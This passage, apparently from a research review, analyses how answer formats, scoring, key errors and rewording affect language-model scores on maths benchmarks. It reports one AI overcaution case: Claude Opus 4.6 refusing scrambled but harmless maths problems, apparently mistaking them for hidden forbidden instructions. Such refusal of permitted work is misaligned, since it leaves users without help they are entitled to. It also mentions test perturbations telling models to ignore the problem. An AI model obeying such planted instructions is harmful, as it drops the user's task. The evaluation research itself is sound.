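They measured exploitation as the accuracy gained from options beyond what guessing would give:

exploitation = (accuracy with options − 1/m) − (accuracy without options) × (1 − 1/m)

With four answer options, exploitation is three-quarters of the corrected gap in the table above, so 15 points of exploitation correspond to a gap of 20 points.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters typically scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they saw none. Reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer, gained most. OpenAI's o3 was an exception because it had already scored 77% without options, which left little room for improvement. These figures pool all the benchmarks, many of which test general knowledge or science, so they do not show the effect on mathematics alone. A rule-based grader marked the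 answers given without options, and any correct answers it failed to recognise would have widened the gap.

When models had to finish reasoning before they saw the options, their multiple-choice scores predicted their open-answer performance fairly well. Seeing the options while reasoning was therefore the main cause of the inflation. Delaying the options works poorly for reasoning models, because most of them cannot answer without reasoning again once the options appear. The Qwen3 models were an exception, because users can turn off their reasoning for the step in which they choose an option.

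Raman and colleagues also looked for the shortcuts behind the gains. Choosing the option nearest to a wrong result explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model succeeded with options and failed without them. Some models beat chance when given the options without the question, and Qwen3 32B did so by 13 points. This worked best on tests that people had originally written as multiple choice. When models did worse than chance, it was usually on a test that had begun as open questions, as GSM8K and MATH did. In mathematics, then, the options alone probably reveal little, and a model has to combine them with the question, by testing them or by detecting that its own result is not listed.

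In a further test, the researchers replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct", which was the right choice in a quarter of four-option questions. Most reasoning models lost between 2 and 15 points, even though they could first reason without seeing the options. This supports the view that the models work backwards from the options, a method that fails when the solution is not listed.

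### Right total, wrong items

The clearest evidence on mathematics alone comes from Chandak and colleagues, who tested Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest level of MATH. They graded the model's open answers with a reliable rule-based checker and treated its verdicts as correct. They then measured how well other ways of testing agreed with those verdicts, item by item, using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

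Multiple choice had an agreement score of 0.26 with the truth. In 85% of the disagreements, the model got the item right with options and wrong without them. A stricter version presented each option separately and gave credit only if the model accepted the right one and rejected all the others. It put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the roughly 52% from its open answers, but its agreement score was only 0.43. Because it misclassified many individual items, it is less reliable for identifying which problems a model can solve than for estimating overall accuracy.

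A language model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 when it was given the answer key and asked whether the open answer matched it. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached only 0.72 when it had to judge the answers without the key.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice. The small grader marked the same responses as the rule-based checker, whereas multiple choice needed a new response from the model, so some of its disagreement is probably ordinary variation between runs. But that variation can't explain why 85% of the disagreements went one way. In the same series of models, even the 7-billion-parameter version seemed to have nearly mastered the hard MATH problems when they were multiple choice, while the 32-billion-parameter version got only around 60% of them right in open form.

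### Options for a model that had run out of room

In *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance*, Huang and Liu (2026) separated the information in the options from the act of choosing a letter by always asking for a mathematical value, whether or not the model saw any options.

The researchers began with 800 problems that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, had already attempted with a limit of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). On 198 of these, the model reached the limit without giving a final answer. The researchers then asked it these problems again with a limit of 32 tokens, enough to state an answer but not to work one out. They gave it its unfinished draft, four candidate answers, or both.

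| What the model received | Correct out of 198 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 18 | 9.09% |
| Question and draft | 67 | 33.84% |
| Question and options | 92 | 46.46% |
| Question, draft and options | 118 | 59.60% |

All 198 problems are in this group because the model had failed to finish them, so the percentages are recovery rates after a failure. They don't estimate how well the model does on the full 800 problems or on mathematics in general.

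Within the group, options raised accuracy by 37 points without the draft and by 26 points with it. Guessing accounts for some of this, but after correcting for chance, the 46.46% accuracy with options and no draft is still about 29%, far above the 9% for the question alone. A model with no room to calculate could evidently recognise many answers it couldn't produce. The wrong options probably made this easier than on a real test, because they came from a pool of answers for the same subject and not from mistakes on the same problem. A second model, from DeepSeek, showed the same pattern with the same drafts and options. Its accuracy rose from 27% with the question alone to 69% with options.

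The pattern changed for problems that the model had finished. On 200 of those, adding options raised accuracy from 30.5% to 57.5% when the model did not have its draft. With the draft, which already contained an answer, accuracy was 96% with or without options. The finished and unfinished groups contain different problems, so the contrast between them is only suggestive, but it fits the general picture that the benefit of options depends on how often a model would otherwise be stuck.

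### When options lower the score

Answer options do not always raise a model's score. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, turned 300 GSM8K problems into questions with five options, the last of which was always "Something else". They tested five models from late 2024 or earlier, each with three ways of placing the correct answer. In the fifteen resulting comparisons with open questions, the models scored significantly lower on multiple choice in eight and significantly higher in two.

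Four of the eight losses occurred when "Something else" was always correct. In that arrangement GPT-3.5 fell from 79.6% to 16.67%, although a manual check found its reasoning correct on 80% of the problems. It usually worked out the right number, which was not among the options, and then chose a wrong option instead of "Something else". The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, dropped from 48% to about 11% even when the correct answer was on the list. Both results understate how much arithmetic the models could do.

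The chance correction can be checked against results from the more normal arrangement, in which the correct number always appeared among the first four of five options. GPT-3.5 scored 83.67% with options and 79.6% without, while Gemma 7B scored 67.33% with options and 58.67% without. Correcting for chance lowers GPT-3.5's score with options to 79.6%, the same as its score without them, and Gemma 7B's to 59.2%, close to its score without them. Guessing alone would explain these two gains, but not the much larger ones that Ran and colleagues measured.

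The answer options may explain the difference. Song and colleagues made one wrong answer 5% away from the right one and another 20% away, which makes them hard to rule out with a rough estimate. The problems were also easy, and the models were not trained to reason at length, so the models may have made less use of the options. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, and results from 2024 models are weak evidence about current ones.

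True-or-false questions need even more care. Gemma nearly always replied "true", so it was right on 98.33% of the questions where the answer was "true" and 10% of those where it was "false". On a test where half the answers were "true", Gemma would score 54%, close to its 59% on open questions. Correcting for chance with two options reduces that 54% to about 8%.

### Rules about the form of the answer

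Open-ended questions also have format rules, and these mostly lower models' scores. In an extreme example from their preparations, Huang and Liu used 65 other problems with the same limit of 32 tokens. Their first instruction allowed the model to continue its derivation, and it gave no valid final answer in 390 attempts. When they told it to write only one line with the answer, all 390 responses had the right form. An evaluator who kept the first instruction would have recorded an accuracy of zero, even if the model could solve the problems.

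A less extreme token limit can also lower scores considerably. In the main experiment, asking again with the draft attached produced 67 correct answers, or 8.4 points on the original 800 problems. The drafts seem to have contained many of these answers already, since the last 600 tokens or so of a draft helped almost as much as all of it, while the first 600 helped very little. With a higher limit, a model would presumably have finished some of those problems without being asked again.

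Many commercial applications require output in a strict structure, usually JSON, which puts each piece of information in a labelled field. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) compared JSON output with free reasoning on 100 of the hardest MATH problems. The JSON prompt required the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. A third prompt required the same content in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of the structure from that of longer instructions.

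| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

On GSM8K, where all the models scored near or above 90%, JSON changed accuracy by at most 4 points in either direction.

Haiku's large loss came mostly from the token limit. At the standard limit of 2,048 tokens, 49% of its JSON responses were cut off. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 84%. None of GPT-4o-mini's responses hit the limit, and raising it improved the model's score by only about 2 points. Letting the model reason freely before filling in the JSON recovered most of its lost accuracy, bringing it to 56.7%. This suggests that GPT-4o-mini could do the mathematics but did it less well when it had to follow the JSON structure at the same time.

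Fan argues that both losses come from a shortage of "capacity", which strong models have to spare. The recovery after delayed formatting is consistent with that, but the term covers both running out of tokens and reasoning worse within the token limit, and the experiments don't measure the second directly. Some of the harm also has a simpler cause, which is that the model had no place to write its steps. GPT-4o fell to 17% when the JSON had a field for the answer but none for the working. With an added field for reasoning, it scored 58.7%, slightly above its score for free reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues found much the same effect in 2021.

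The evidence that JSON doesn't hurt strong models is also weaker than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the JSON test on Sonnet, the model scored 60% and 63%. He attributes the difference to changes in the provider's systems and kept the original figures. He may be right, but Sonnet's scores under the other prompts stayed stable, so those changes would have had to affect only the JSON prompt. On 133 AIME problems, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% with free reasoning to 91.0% with JSON. With JSON, it missed ten problems it had solved with free reasoning and solved three it had missed, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.092).

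### Effects that come from the marking

In some experiments, the model does equally well in every format and the scoring method creates the gap. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve versions of the instructions for each benchmark. One was ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. The usual software for this test counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, rather than reading a written answer. Under this method, changing the option labels from letters to numbers reversed the order of four models.

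Across all twelve versions, the average rank correlation between the orderings of those four models was 0.30, where 1 means the same order every time. When another language model read the written answers and compared them with the key, the correlation rose to 0.92, and the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the versions fell from 28 points to half a point. These models could answer the questions in every version, but the older scoring method had often failed to detect this.

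MATH is the only mathematics benchmark of the six, and changing the scoring method made almost no difference there. The correlation was 0.959 with a rule-based checker that recognises equivalent expressions and 0.965 with a model as judge. The ARC-Challenge figures are therefore a reason for caution about scoring by probabilities, but they don't show that poor marking explains the format gaps on mathematics benchmarks with a good checker.

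A stable average can hide changes on single problems. Hua and colleagues had people check GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 MATH questions under all twelve versions of the instructions. On 68% of the questions, the answers were judged the same way under every version. On the other 16 questions, at least one version led to a different result, but the gains and losses largely cancelled in the average.

Even good grading software can give wrong scores if the answer key is wrong. FrontierMath, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of very hard problems by professional mathematicians. According to Our World in Data, the original version had 350 problems. A model submitted its final answer to each as Python code and got one point or zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The new version has 338,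 so Epoch appears to have repaired most of the faulty problems instead of dropping them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical".

Errors of this kind almost always lower scores on open questions, because a model that solves the problem gets no credit and one that fails is very unlikely to match the key's wrong answer. If every error had made the key wrong, a model that solved every problem would have scored 58% on the old version. The actual loss was probably smaller, and it would have been greatest for the strongest models, which had the most correct answers to lose. On a multiple-choice test, the same errors could have gone unnoticed, as they did on AtmosSci-Bench, where Gemini usually picked the keyed option anyway.

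### Telling the effects apart

An evaluator can often find how much of a gap comes from scoring by marking the same stored responses again. Because the responses don't change, any change in accuracy comes from the marking. When Ran and colleagues loosened their tolerance, the gap hardly changed, which rules out strict rounding as the main cause. When they removed the defective templates, Gemini's gap halved, so those templates had caused about half of it.

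Answer options still raise scores after this kind of check, and no other effect in these experiments raises them by much. Whether this counts as inflation depends on what the score is used to claim. Recognising a correct answer is a real ability, but someone who reads a multiple-choice score as the share of problems a model can solve will overestimate that share, perhaps by 10 to 30 points on hard calculations and by little more than the guessing rate on easy ones with well-chosen options.

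Token limits and elaborate output structures lower scores. Raising the token limit tests whether the limit caused the loss. With a larger limit, Haiku's loss nearly disappeared, so it was poor evidence about Haiku's mathematical ability. GPT-4o-mini still lost points, which shows a real weakness at doing mathematics inside a complicated output structure, though not an inability to do the mathematics.

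GSM8K, MATH and AIME normally ask for open answers, so multiple-choice options do not inflate their usual published scores. Their rules for giving and marking answers are more likely to lower a model's score than to raise it. If the scores still overstate what models can do, the more likely cause is the questions, whose wording and numbers have been public for years.

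## Experiments that reword a problem and keep its mathematics

If a model's success depends on a problem's published wording, its accuracy should fall when the problem is reworded without changing the mathematics. Researchers have tested this with theorems, school word problems and competition questions. Strong models usually lose few or no points of accuracy, and small models often lose more. Part of the loss comes from rewordings that changed the question by mistake.

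### Theorems in eight kinds of wording

*FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) asked nine models whether mathematical statements were true. It took 103 theorems from Lean's mathematical library, all verified by computer, and had GPT-4o reword each theorem once for every family of rewordings that suited it. The failure rates below are averages for four chat models on 50 of the theorems.

| Family | Example of the change | Failure rate |
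|---|---|---|
| Connective | "if and only if" becomes "exactly when" | 22.2% |
| Definition | "prime" becomes "has exactly two positive divisors" | 8.7% |
| Comparison order | √x ≥ 0 becomes 0 ≤ √x | 8.3% |
| Equivalent statement | the same fact in another mathematical idiom | 7.3% |
| Synonyms | a word gives way to one with the same meaning | 5.3% |
| Active or passive | "n divides 0" becomes "0 is divisible by n" | 5.2% |
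| Quantifier | "every" becomes "any" | 4.0% |
| Notation | n mod n becomes n % n | 4.0% |

Lean did not check the rewordings. For those, Thomas and Thomas relied on computer algebra, fixed templates and human reviewers.

The main comparison uses the same 50 theorems, written as 366 statements including the originals. Every statement was supposed to be true, and the models had to answer with only TRUE or FALSE. The last column of the next table gives a flip rate from a later check with repeated samples.

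| Model | Accuracy | All-forms accuracy | Flip rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.4% | 82% | 4.0% (0–10) |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 82% | 8.5% (2–17) |
| o4-mini | 96.4% | 80% | 10.0% (2–20), single run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.0% | 80% | 8.2% (2–16) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.3% | 78% | 10.6% (2–21) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93.0% | 78% | 18.4% (8–31), single run |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2% | 74% | 10.6% (2–19) |
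| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 66% | no figure |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 50% | 35.4% (23–50) |

DeepSeek V3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are 10 points apart in accuracy and 32 points apart in all-forms accuracy. All-forms accuracy magnifies any difference in accuracy when each theorem has seven or so forms, so the larger gap is not, on its own, strong evidence that Haiku is more sensitive to wording. To measure how much of the gap this effect explains, Thomas and Thomas shuffled each model's right and wrong answers across all the statements, which keeps the model's accuracy but breaks any link between an answer and its theorem. They recalculated all-forms accuracy after each of 10,000 shuffles. The shuffled answers gave a gap of 40.3 points, larger than the real one.

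The models' actual all-forms accuracy averaged about 9 points higher than the shuffled figure, so their errors cluster on particular theorems. Thomas and Thomas treat this clustering as the part of the result that arithmetic doesn't explain. But it is weak evidence of sensitivity to wording, because the same clustering would appear if some theorems were harder than others in every wording.

### Flips on theorems that every model knew

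A better comparison uses only the 43 theorems that all the models judged correctly in the original form. Thomas and Thomas removed rewordings that had failed an audit, then counted how many of these theorems each model misjudged in at least one remaining rewording. DeepSeek V3 misjudged 2 (4.7%) and Haiku misjudged 18 (41.9%). The gap was similar on the full set of 103 theorems. All the models judged 84 of those correctly in the original form, and DeepSeek V3 misjudged 9.5% of the 84 in at least one rewording, compared with 41.7% for Haiku.

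This removes differences in which theorems a model knows, but the gap still depends on the number of rewordings. With six rewordings per theorem, a model that fails 9% of rewordings at random will flip on 43% of theorems, and one that fails 1% will flip on about 6%, a gap of 37 points. With one rewording per theorem, the gap would be 8 points. On the statements from these 43 theorems, the models' accuracy ranged only from 87% to 97%. Haiku does worse than DeepSeek V3 on rewordings of theorems it knows, but saying that it gets about one reworded statement in eight wrong describes this weakness more fairly than saying that it flips on four theorems in ten.

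To check whether the flips were due to chance, Thomas and Thomas asked each question eight times with some randomness in the model's answers. They called a flip systematic if the model got the reworded statement right in at most two of the eight attempts. Haiku's flip rate was 37.5% counting all flips and 35.4% counting only systematic ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 12.8% and 10.6%. Nearly all the flips were therefore repeatable, which is stronger evidence than most rewording experiments provide.

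The check also gives only weak support for ranking the models. Six of them have flip rates between 4% and 11%, with intervals that overlap heavily. Thomas and Thomas write that Haiku's interval is separate from every other model's, but it overlaps with DeepSeek R1's, since Haiku's lower end is 23% and DeepSeek R1's upper end is 31%. It is safe to conclude only that Haiku flips more than most of the others.

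### What a one-word verdict measures

Most of the models had an output limit of 20 tokens, so they had to give a verdict without showing any working. A model that has trouble with "0 ≤ √x" might well get it right if it could first rewrite it as "√x ≥ 0". The two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1, had 4,096 tokens and still changed their verdicts between wordings at least about as often as the others. On a harder set of 100 theorems, where accuracy ranged from 38% to 81%, the same two models varied least between wordings. Reasoning before answering may therefore help mainly with hard theorems.

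Because the original statements are all true, a model that answers FALSE whenever a sentence looks odd will appear inconsistent. Thomas and Thomas tested this by writing a false version of each of the 50 theorems with one subtle change, such as a missing condition, and giving reworded true and false statements to the two Claude models. Rewording led Haiku to reject 39.6% of the true theorems it had accepted, but to accept 14.6% of the false statements it had rejected. For Sonnet the figures were 12.8% and 6.7%. Thomas and Thomas interpret this as a loss of knowledge. But the same pattern would appear if the models were more inclined to answer FALSE to unfamiliar sentences, which is partly a habit of answering rather than a lack of knowledge.

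Some of the "wrong" answers are also defensible. In one published failure, Sonnet answered FALSE when asked whether 0 is less than or equal to the square root of x for any real number x. The statement is true in Lean, which defines the square root of a negative number as 0. In ordinary mathematics a negative number has no real square root, so a careful student might also answer FALSE. Another failure concerns whether every natural number leaves remainder zero when divided by itself, which is true for 0 only under Lean's convention. The model was still inconsistent, since it accepted both statements when they were worded differently, but it is unclear which of its answers was the mistake.

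The ranking of the models also changes from one family to another. On comparison order, GPT-4o made no errors and Sonnet failed 16.7% of the statements, while on definitions GPT-4o failed 10% and Sonnet 6%. If a benchmark included only one of these families, the choice of family could therefore determine which model ranked higher. These particular reversals are uncertain, though. The two smallest families have only 24 and 26 statements in the full set, so one answer changes the failure rate by about four percentage points, and Sonnet's failure rate on comparison order fell to 8.3% when all 103 theorems were included.

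### When the rewording is wrong

The connective family had by far the highest failure rate, and about half of those failures came from bad rewordings. For example, GPT-4o reworded the theorem that a number dividing two others also divides their sum as "a number divides the sum of two numbers exactly when it divides each". This is false, because 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1, so models that correctly answered FALSE were marked wrong. Thomas and Thomas had two people check 15 connective rewordings, and 7 were wrong in this way. Without those 7, the failure rate fell from 22.2% to about 11%.

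Thomas and Thomas also propose finding such errors automatically, by treating a rewording as suspect if most models solve the original problem but fail the reworded one. With nine models, their rule flags a rewording that at least six fail, and it caught all seven of the bad connectives.

They then applied the method with four models to MathCheck, an existing benchmark that includes reworded school problems. It flagged 4 of the 129 rewordings, and deleting those moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. GPT-4o had solved 122 of the 129 problems in both wordings and now had 119 of 125, while Haiku stayed at 121 and DeepSeek V3 at 120. GPT-4o fell because it had matched the answer key on three of the deleted rewordings and the other models hadn't.

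Thomas and Thomas conclude that the faulty rewordings had inflated GPT-4o's score. This may be true, particularly if GPT-4o remembered the published answers, but their rule can't establish it, because it deletes any rewording that most models fail. A model that answers one correctly therefore loses marks, even if the rewording is faithful and merely hard. One of the four asks how far beyond a danger zone someone can stand and still hit a target. Three models gave the length of the throw, 1,200 feet, instead of the 200 feet by which it exceeds the zone. Either a misleading question or careless reading could explain this error.

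The rule also misses errors. When Thomas and Thomas read 40 of the MathCheck problems themselves, they found four other faulty rewordings. One contains a garbled sentence that, taken literally, leads to 998, but the answer key lists 498. The automatic check had passed all four because the models still gave the answers in the key. Agreement among models is a quick way to find rewordings that someone should read, but it is not a good reason to delete them unread.

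### The same problem with a new story

Teachers who want to reuse an exam question often change the story and keep the calculation. Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, imitated this with 130 competition problems, half from MATH and half from the website Art of Problem Solving. Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrote every problem twice, changing the names, the setting and the letters used for unknowns while keeping the numbers and the answer. The researchers checked the 520 variants by hand and tested 34 models on them.

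| Model | Original | New story | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 75.4% | 63.8% | −11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 58.4% | 48.9% | −9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.3% | 77.1% | −5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.6% | 79.4% | +1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 84.8% | −4.4 |
| Claude Opus | 75.4% | 72.1% | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 96.4% | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.7% | 96.9% | −0.8 |

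Twenty-eight of the 34 models did worse on the new stories. Most of the drops are small compared with the uncertainty, since one original problem is worth 0.8 points, the same amount GPT-5 lost. The two largest drops, both in models with about 1.5 billion parameters, are harder to attribute to chance. Larger models tend to lose less, but not always, as the Qwen3 results show.

The new stories were not always faithful. In an example that Kirtane and colleagues print to explain their method, two dog walkers are responsible for 16 and 12 dogs. The ratio of their pay would be the same if the first walked 4x more dogs, or if x of the second walker's dogs went to the first. This gives the equation

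(16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x)

and x = 5. In the new version, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies, and the ratio compares her first editions with his signed copies. But if Bob gives Alice y signed copies, she doesn't gain any first editions. Read literally, the problem says

(16 + 4y)/12 = 16/(12 − y)

and the answer is 8, while the key still says 5.

This flaw may have influenced the study's design. Kirtane and colleagues chose full rewriting over milder changes partly because it lowered strong models' scores the most in a pilot on a single problem. GPT-4o solved the original in all five runs but the full rewrite in only one. The pilot appears to have used the dog-walking problem. If so, some models may have lost marks for reading the new version correctly.

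Such flaws probably don't explain the largest losses. GPT-5 gave the answer in the key on 96.9% of the variants, so nearly all of them can be read in a way that leads to that answer. But a strong model might be better at guessing the intended meaning of a muddled question, in which case the flaws would widen the gap between strong and weak models.

Memorised wording doesn't explain the pattern well either. Models have probably seen the MATH problems more often than the others, so if this were the cause, new stories should reduce accuracy most on those problems. Instead, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by less than 1 point on the MATH problems and by almost 10 on those from Art of Problem Solving. For OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, the drops were 5 and 18 points. The Art of Problem Solving problems were harder for both models, which suggests that a new story reduces accuracy most when a model can only just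 solve the problem.

### Small average losses and many changed answers

Models usually score a few points lower when a problem is reworded but its story and mathematics stay the same. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, paraphrased 989 problems from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500 and tested 13 models. On GSM8K, accuracy averaged over all wordings was 3 to 6 points below accuracy on the original wording. The drop was similar for weaker and stronger models. Qwen3-0.6B, which solved 63% of the originals, dropped 4.4 points, and GPT-4.1, which solved 94%, dropped 4.3.

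A loss that is the same for weak and strong models could come from flawed paraphrases. If about 5% of the paraphrases had changed the question, every model would lose roughly that much. Faghih and colleagues filtered the paraphrases with two automatic checks, then had people review about 1,250 pairs. The reviewers agreed that the questions matched in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. The remaining 2% to 8% would be enough to explain the loss, but the researchers report that a stricter check with several judges left their conclusions unchanged.

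The main finding is that a model's results on individual problems can differ between wordings even when its overall score does not. GPT-4o scored 79.2% on the MATH problems both in the original wording and by majority vote over all the wordings, but the two results differed on 9.7% of the problems, with gains and losses cancelling out. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 was right in some wordings and wrong in others for 15% of the problems, and Qwen3-0.6B for 48%.

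Faghih and colleagues attribute these changes to wording because they ran the models without randomness. This removes variation between runs of the same prompt, but not the model's uncertainty. If a model would solve a problem in 60% of attempts sampled with randomness, any change to the text, even an extra comma, can change whether its single answer is correct. An experimenter can distinguish such borderline problems from real dependence on wording only by sampling each version several times, as Thomas and Thomas did.

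Stronger paraphrasing doesn't seem to lower accuracy much further. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) reworded 100 GSM8K problems at five levels of severity. Accuracy on the reworded problems, with more weight given to the most heavily changed texts, was lower than on the originals by 1.5 points for o4-mini, 2.6 for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and 3.8 for the small model Phi4-mini. No model fell below 80% of its original accuracy at any level of paraphrasing, though all four did when Golsefid added instructions that contradicted the task, such as to ignore the problem and do something else. Those additions test which instruction a model follows and are little evidence of its mathematical ability.

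### Text that a reader would have to decode

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses after applying 14 changes to the AIME 2024 problems. Most of the changes turn the problem into a puzzle that the model has to decode first, so the losses may not reflect reasoning alone.

| What happens to the text | Number of changes | How it looks to a person |
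|---|---|---|
| The sentences come in reverse order, or "not not" appears before some words | 2 | Odd but readable |
| Code words replace ordinary ones, with a key in the prompt | 2 | Readable with the key |
| Other solved problems come first and fill most of the model's memory | 1 | Normal, after a very long wait |
| Lines of a second problem alternate with lines of the first | 1 | Readable with care |
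| Words or letters alternate with those of a second problem | 2 | Garbled |
| The words of the text, or the letters of each word, run backwards | 2 | Garbled |
| The letters follow a zigzag, a snake or the edge of a rectangle | 4 | Garbled |

None of these is a wording a teacher would use, and eight of the 14 garble the text. Golikov and colleagues call the changes trivial for a person with pen, paper and the decoding rule, which the prompt supplies. A person could certainly decode the text, but it would be slow and easy to make mistakes. Language models face a further difficulty because these changes break up the tokens in which they process text.

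Scores fell by an average of only 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did far worse, with average drops of 47% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and 55% for the 7-billion-parameter Nemotron. All the models did fairly well on code words and inserted negations, and the open models did worst on reversed text and grids. Gemini solved 98% of the problems when the text snaked across the grid in rows and 65% when it snaked down in columns. Qwen3 solved 16% and about 1%. The mathematics was identical in both layouts, so the difference must come from decoding the text.

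Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 41.7%, mostly because the model refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to hide forbidden instructions. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, but it doesn't show whether the model could solve the problem.

The experiment would support a claim about reasoning if Golikov and colleagues had also asked the models to decode the text without solving the problems. Instead, they tried to separate decoding from reasoning by giving the models several ordinary problems in one prompt and grading only the last. All the open models and Claude got worse as the number of problems grew, which shows that earlier work can interfere with later work. It doesn't show how many of the scrambled problems the models had read correctly. The open models' collapse on those problems is therefore good evidence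 that they can't decode such text reliably, but it does little to show that they depend on the usual wording of AIME problems.

### Tests of newer models

Few experiments with plain rewording include models from the second half of 2026. In *Magenta* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash paraphrased the 30 problems of AIME 2026. K2-Horizon-375B's accuracy fell from 90% on the original problems to 86.7% on the paraphrases, and its 7-billion-parameter relative's fell from 80% to 70%. These are differences of one and three problems, which could be due to chance. When the same models worked with a system that checks their reasoning in Lean, they solved every problem in both wordings. But *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models often remained sensitive to how a problem was presented even when they solved it by writing and running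 Python.

Post-training, the training that follows a model's first, general stage, may matter more than release date. *Beyond Compression* (2026) tested models on three paraphrases each of 100 competition problems, with 16 attempts at each paraphrase. Before post-training, Qwen3-8B solved at least one paraphrase of 55% of the problems and all three paraphrases of 33%. After it, those figures rose to 90% and 87%. An older mathematics model, DSMath-7B, improved from 22% and 5% to 45% and 20%, so even after post-training it failed at least one paraphrase of more than half the problems it could solve. Higher accuracy by itself raises the share of problems solved in all three forms, but the contrast between the two models fits the other results, in which a model that does well on a set of problems usually solves them in any ordinary wording.

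### Rewording as a remedy

Rewording a problem can also raise accuracy. In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) used a language model to rewrite school problems that five small models had failed. The rewrites used simpler grammar, patterned on a problem that the small model had solved. Granite-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 24.0% to 35.7%, and Qwen-7B's from 84.5% to 88.9%.

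These gains are hard to interpret because Williamson and colleagues rewrote only the problems the models had failed, so accuracy could rise but not fall. The models would probably have solved some of these problems after any change of wording. The researchers also checked only ten of the rewritten problems by hand. They did find independent signs that grammar matters. On GSM8K, the problems that each of the five models failed had more complicated sentences on average than those it solved, but this may be because harder problems tend to have more complicated sentences.

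In *Same Task, Different Statement*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test on 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and programming. A language model rewrote each problem by listing its intermediate goals, recasting it as another type of task, or removing the story. Eight models tried every version. They solved 56.0% of the originals on average, and 83.6% of the problems in at least one version. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model on the originals, gained 21 percentage points.

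The 83.6% is an upper limit that nobody could reach in practice, since it requires knowing afterwards which version worked. It also includes the benefit of extra attempts, which Zhang and colleagues measured for GPT-4o-mini.

| What counts as solving a problem | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|
| One attempt at the original | 43.7% |
| Any of six attempts at the original | 54.8% |
| The original or any of five free paraphrases | 60.3% |
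| The original or any of the stored structured rewrites | 76.0% |

Extra attempts account for about 11 of the 32 points between the first and last rows. Free paraphrasing adds 5 or 6 points, and the structured rewrites add another 16. Part of that last gain may come from help with the problem, since a list of intermediate goals shows the solver what to work out next without giving the answer. In many school problems, working out the next step is the hard part.

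To see how much a user could gain from rewrites, Zhang and colleagues had a model choose them in advance for 1,064 new problems. When the model had no guidance from earlier results, accuracy fell by 5.6 points on the problems it chose to rewrite. When told which kinds of rewrite had suited which kinds of problem, the model rewrote 18.7% of the problems, and accuracy rose by 11 points on those and by 2 points over the whole set. Most of the gain came from logic problems, and the gain in mathematics was half a point.

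## Experiments that change names and numbers, and the re-analyses of them

Rewording a problem leaves its answer unchanged, so a model that has memorised the answer can still give it. Changing the numbers makes a memorised answer wrong, but it can also make the arithmetic harder. Much of the debate about these experiments is over how much of the results the harder arithmetic explains.

### GSM-Symbolic

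The best-known experiment of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025), which a group based mostly at Apple published in October 2024. It turned 100 test questions from GSM8K into templates. In one question, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, so the tube held 14 balls. The template replaces the name, the relative and the numbers with blanks, sets a range for each number, and requires that the numbers add up.

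The researchers filled in each template 50 times to make 50 test sets of 100 questions each. They tested 25 models, with eight solved examples at the start of every prompt. Most of the small open models scored 4 to 8 points lower on the variants than on the originals. GPT-4o scored 95% on the originals and 94.9% on the variants, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, rose from 93% to 94.5%.

For six models the paper also shows what happened when only the names or only the numbers changed.

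| Model | Original | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 87% | 88.6% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Phi-3-medium | 89% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| Phi-3-small | 89% | 88.4% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
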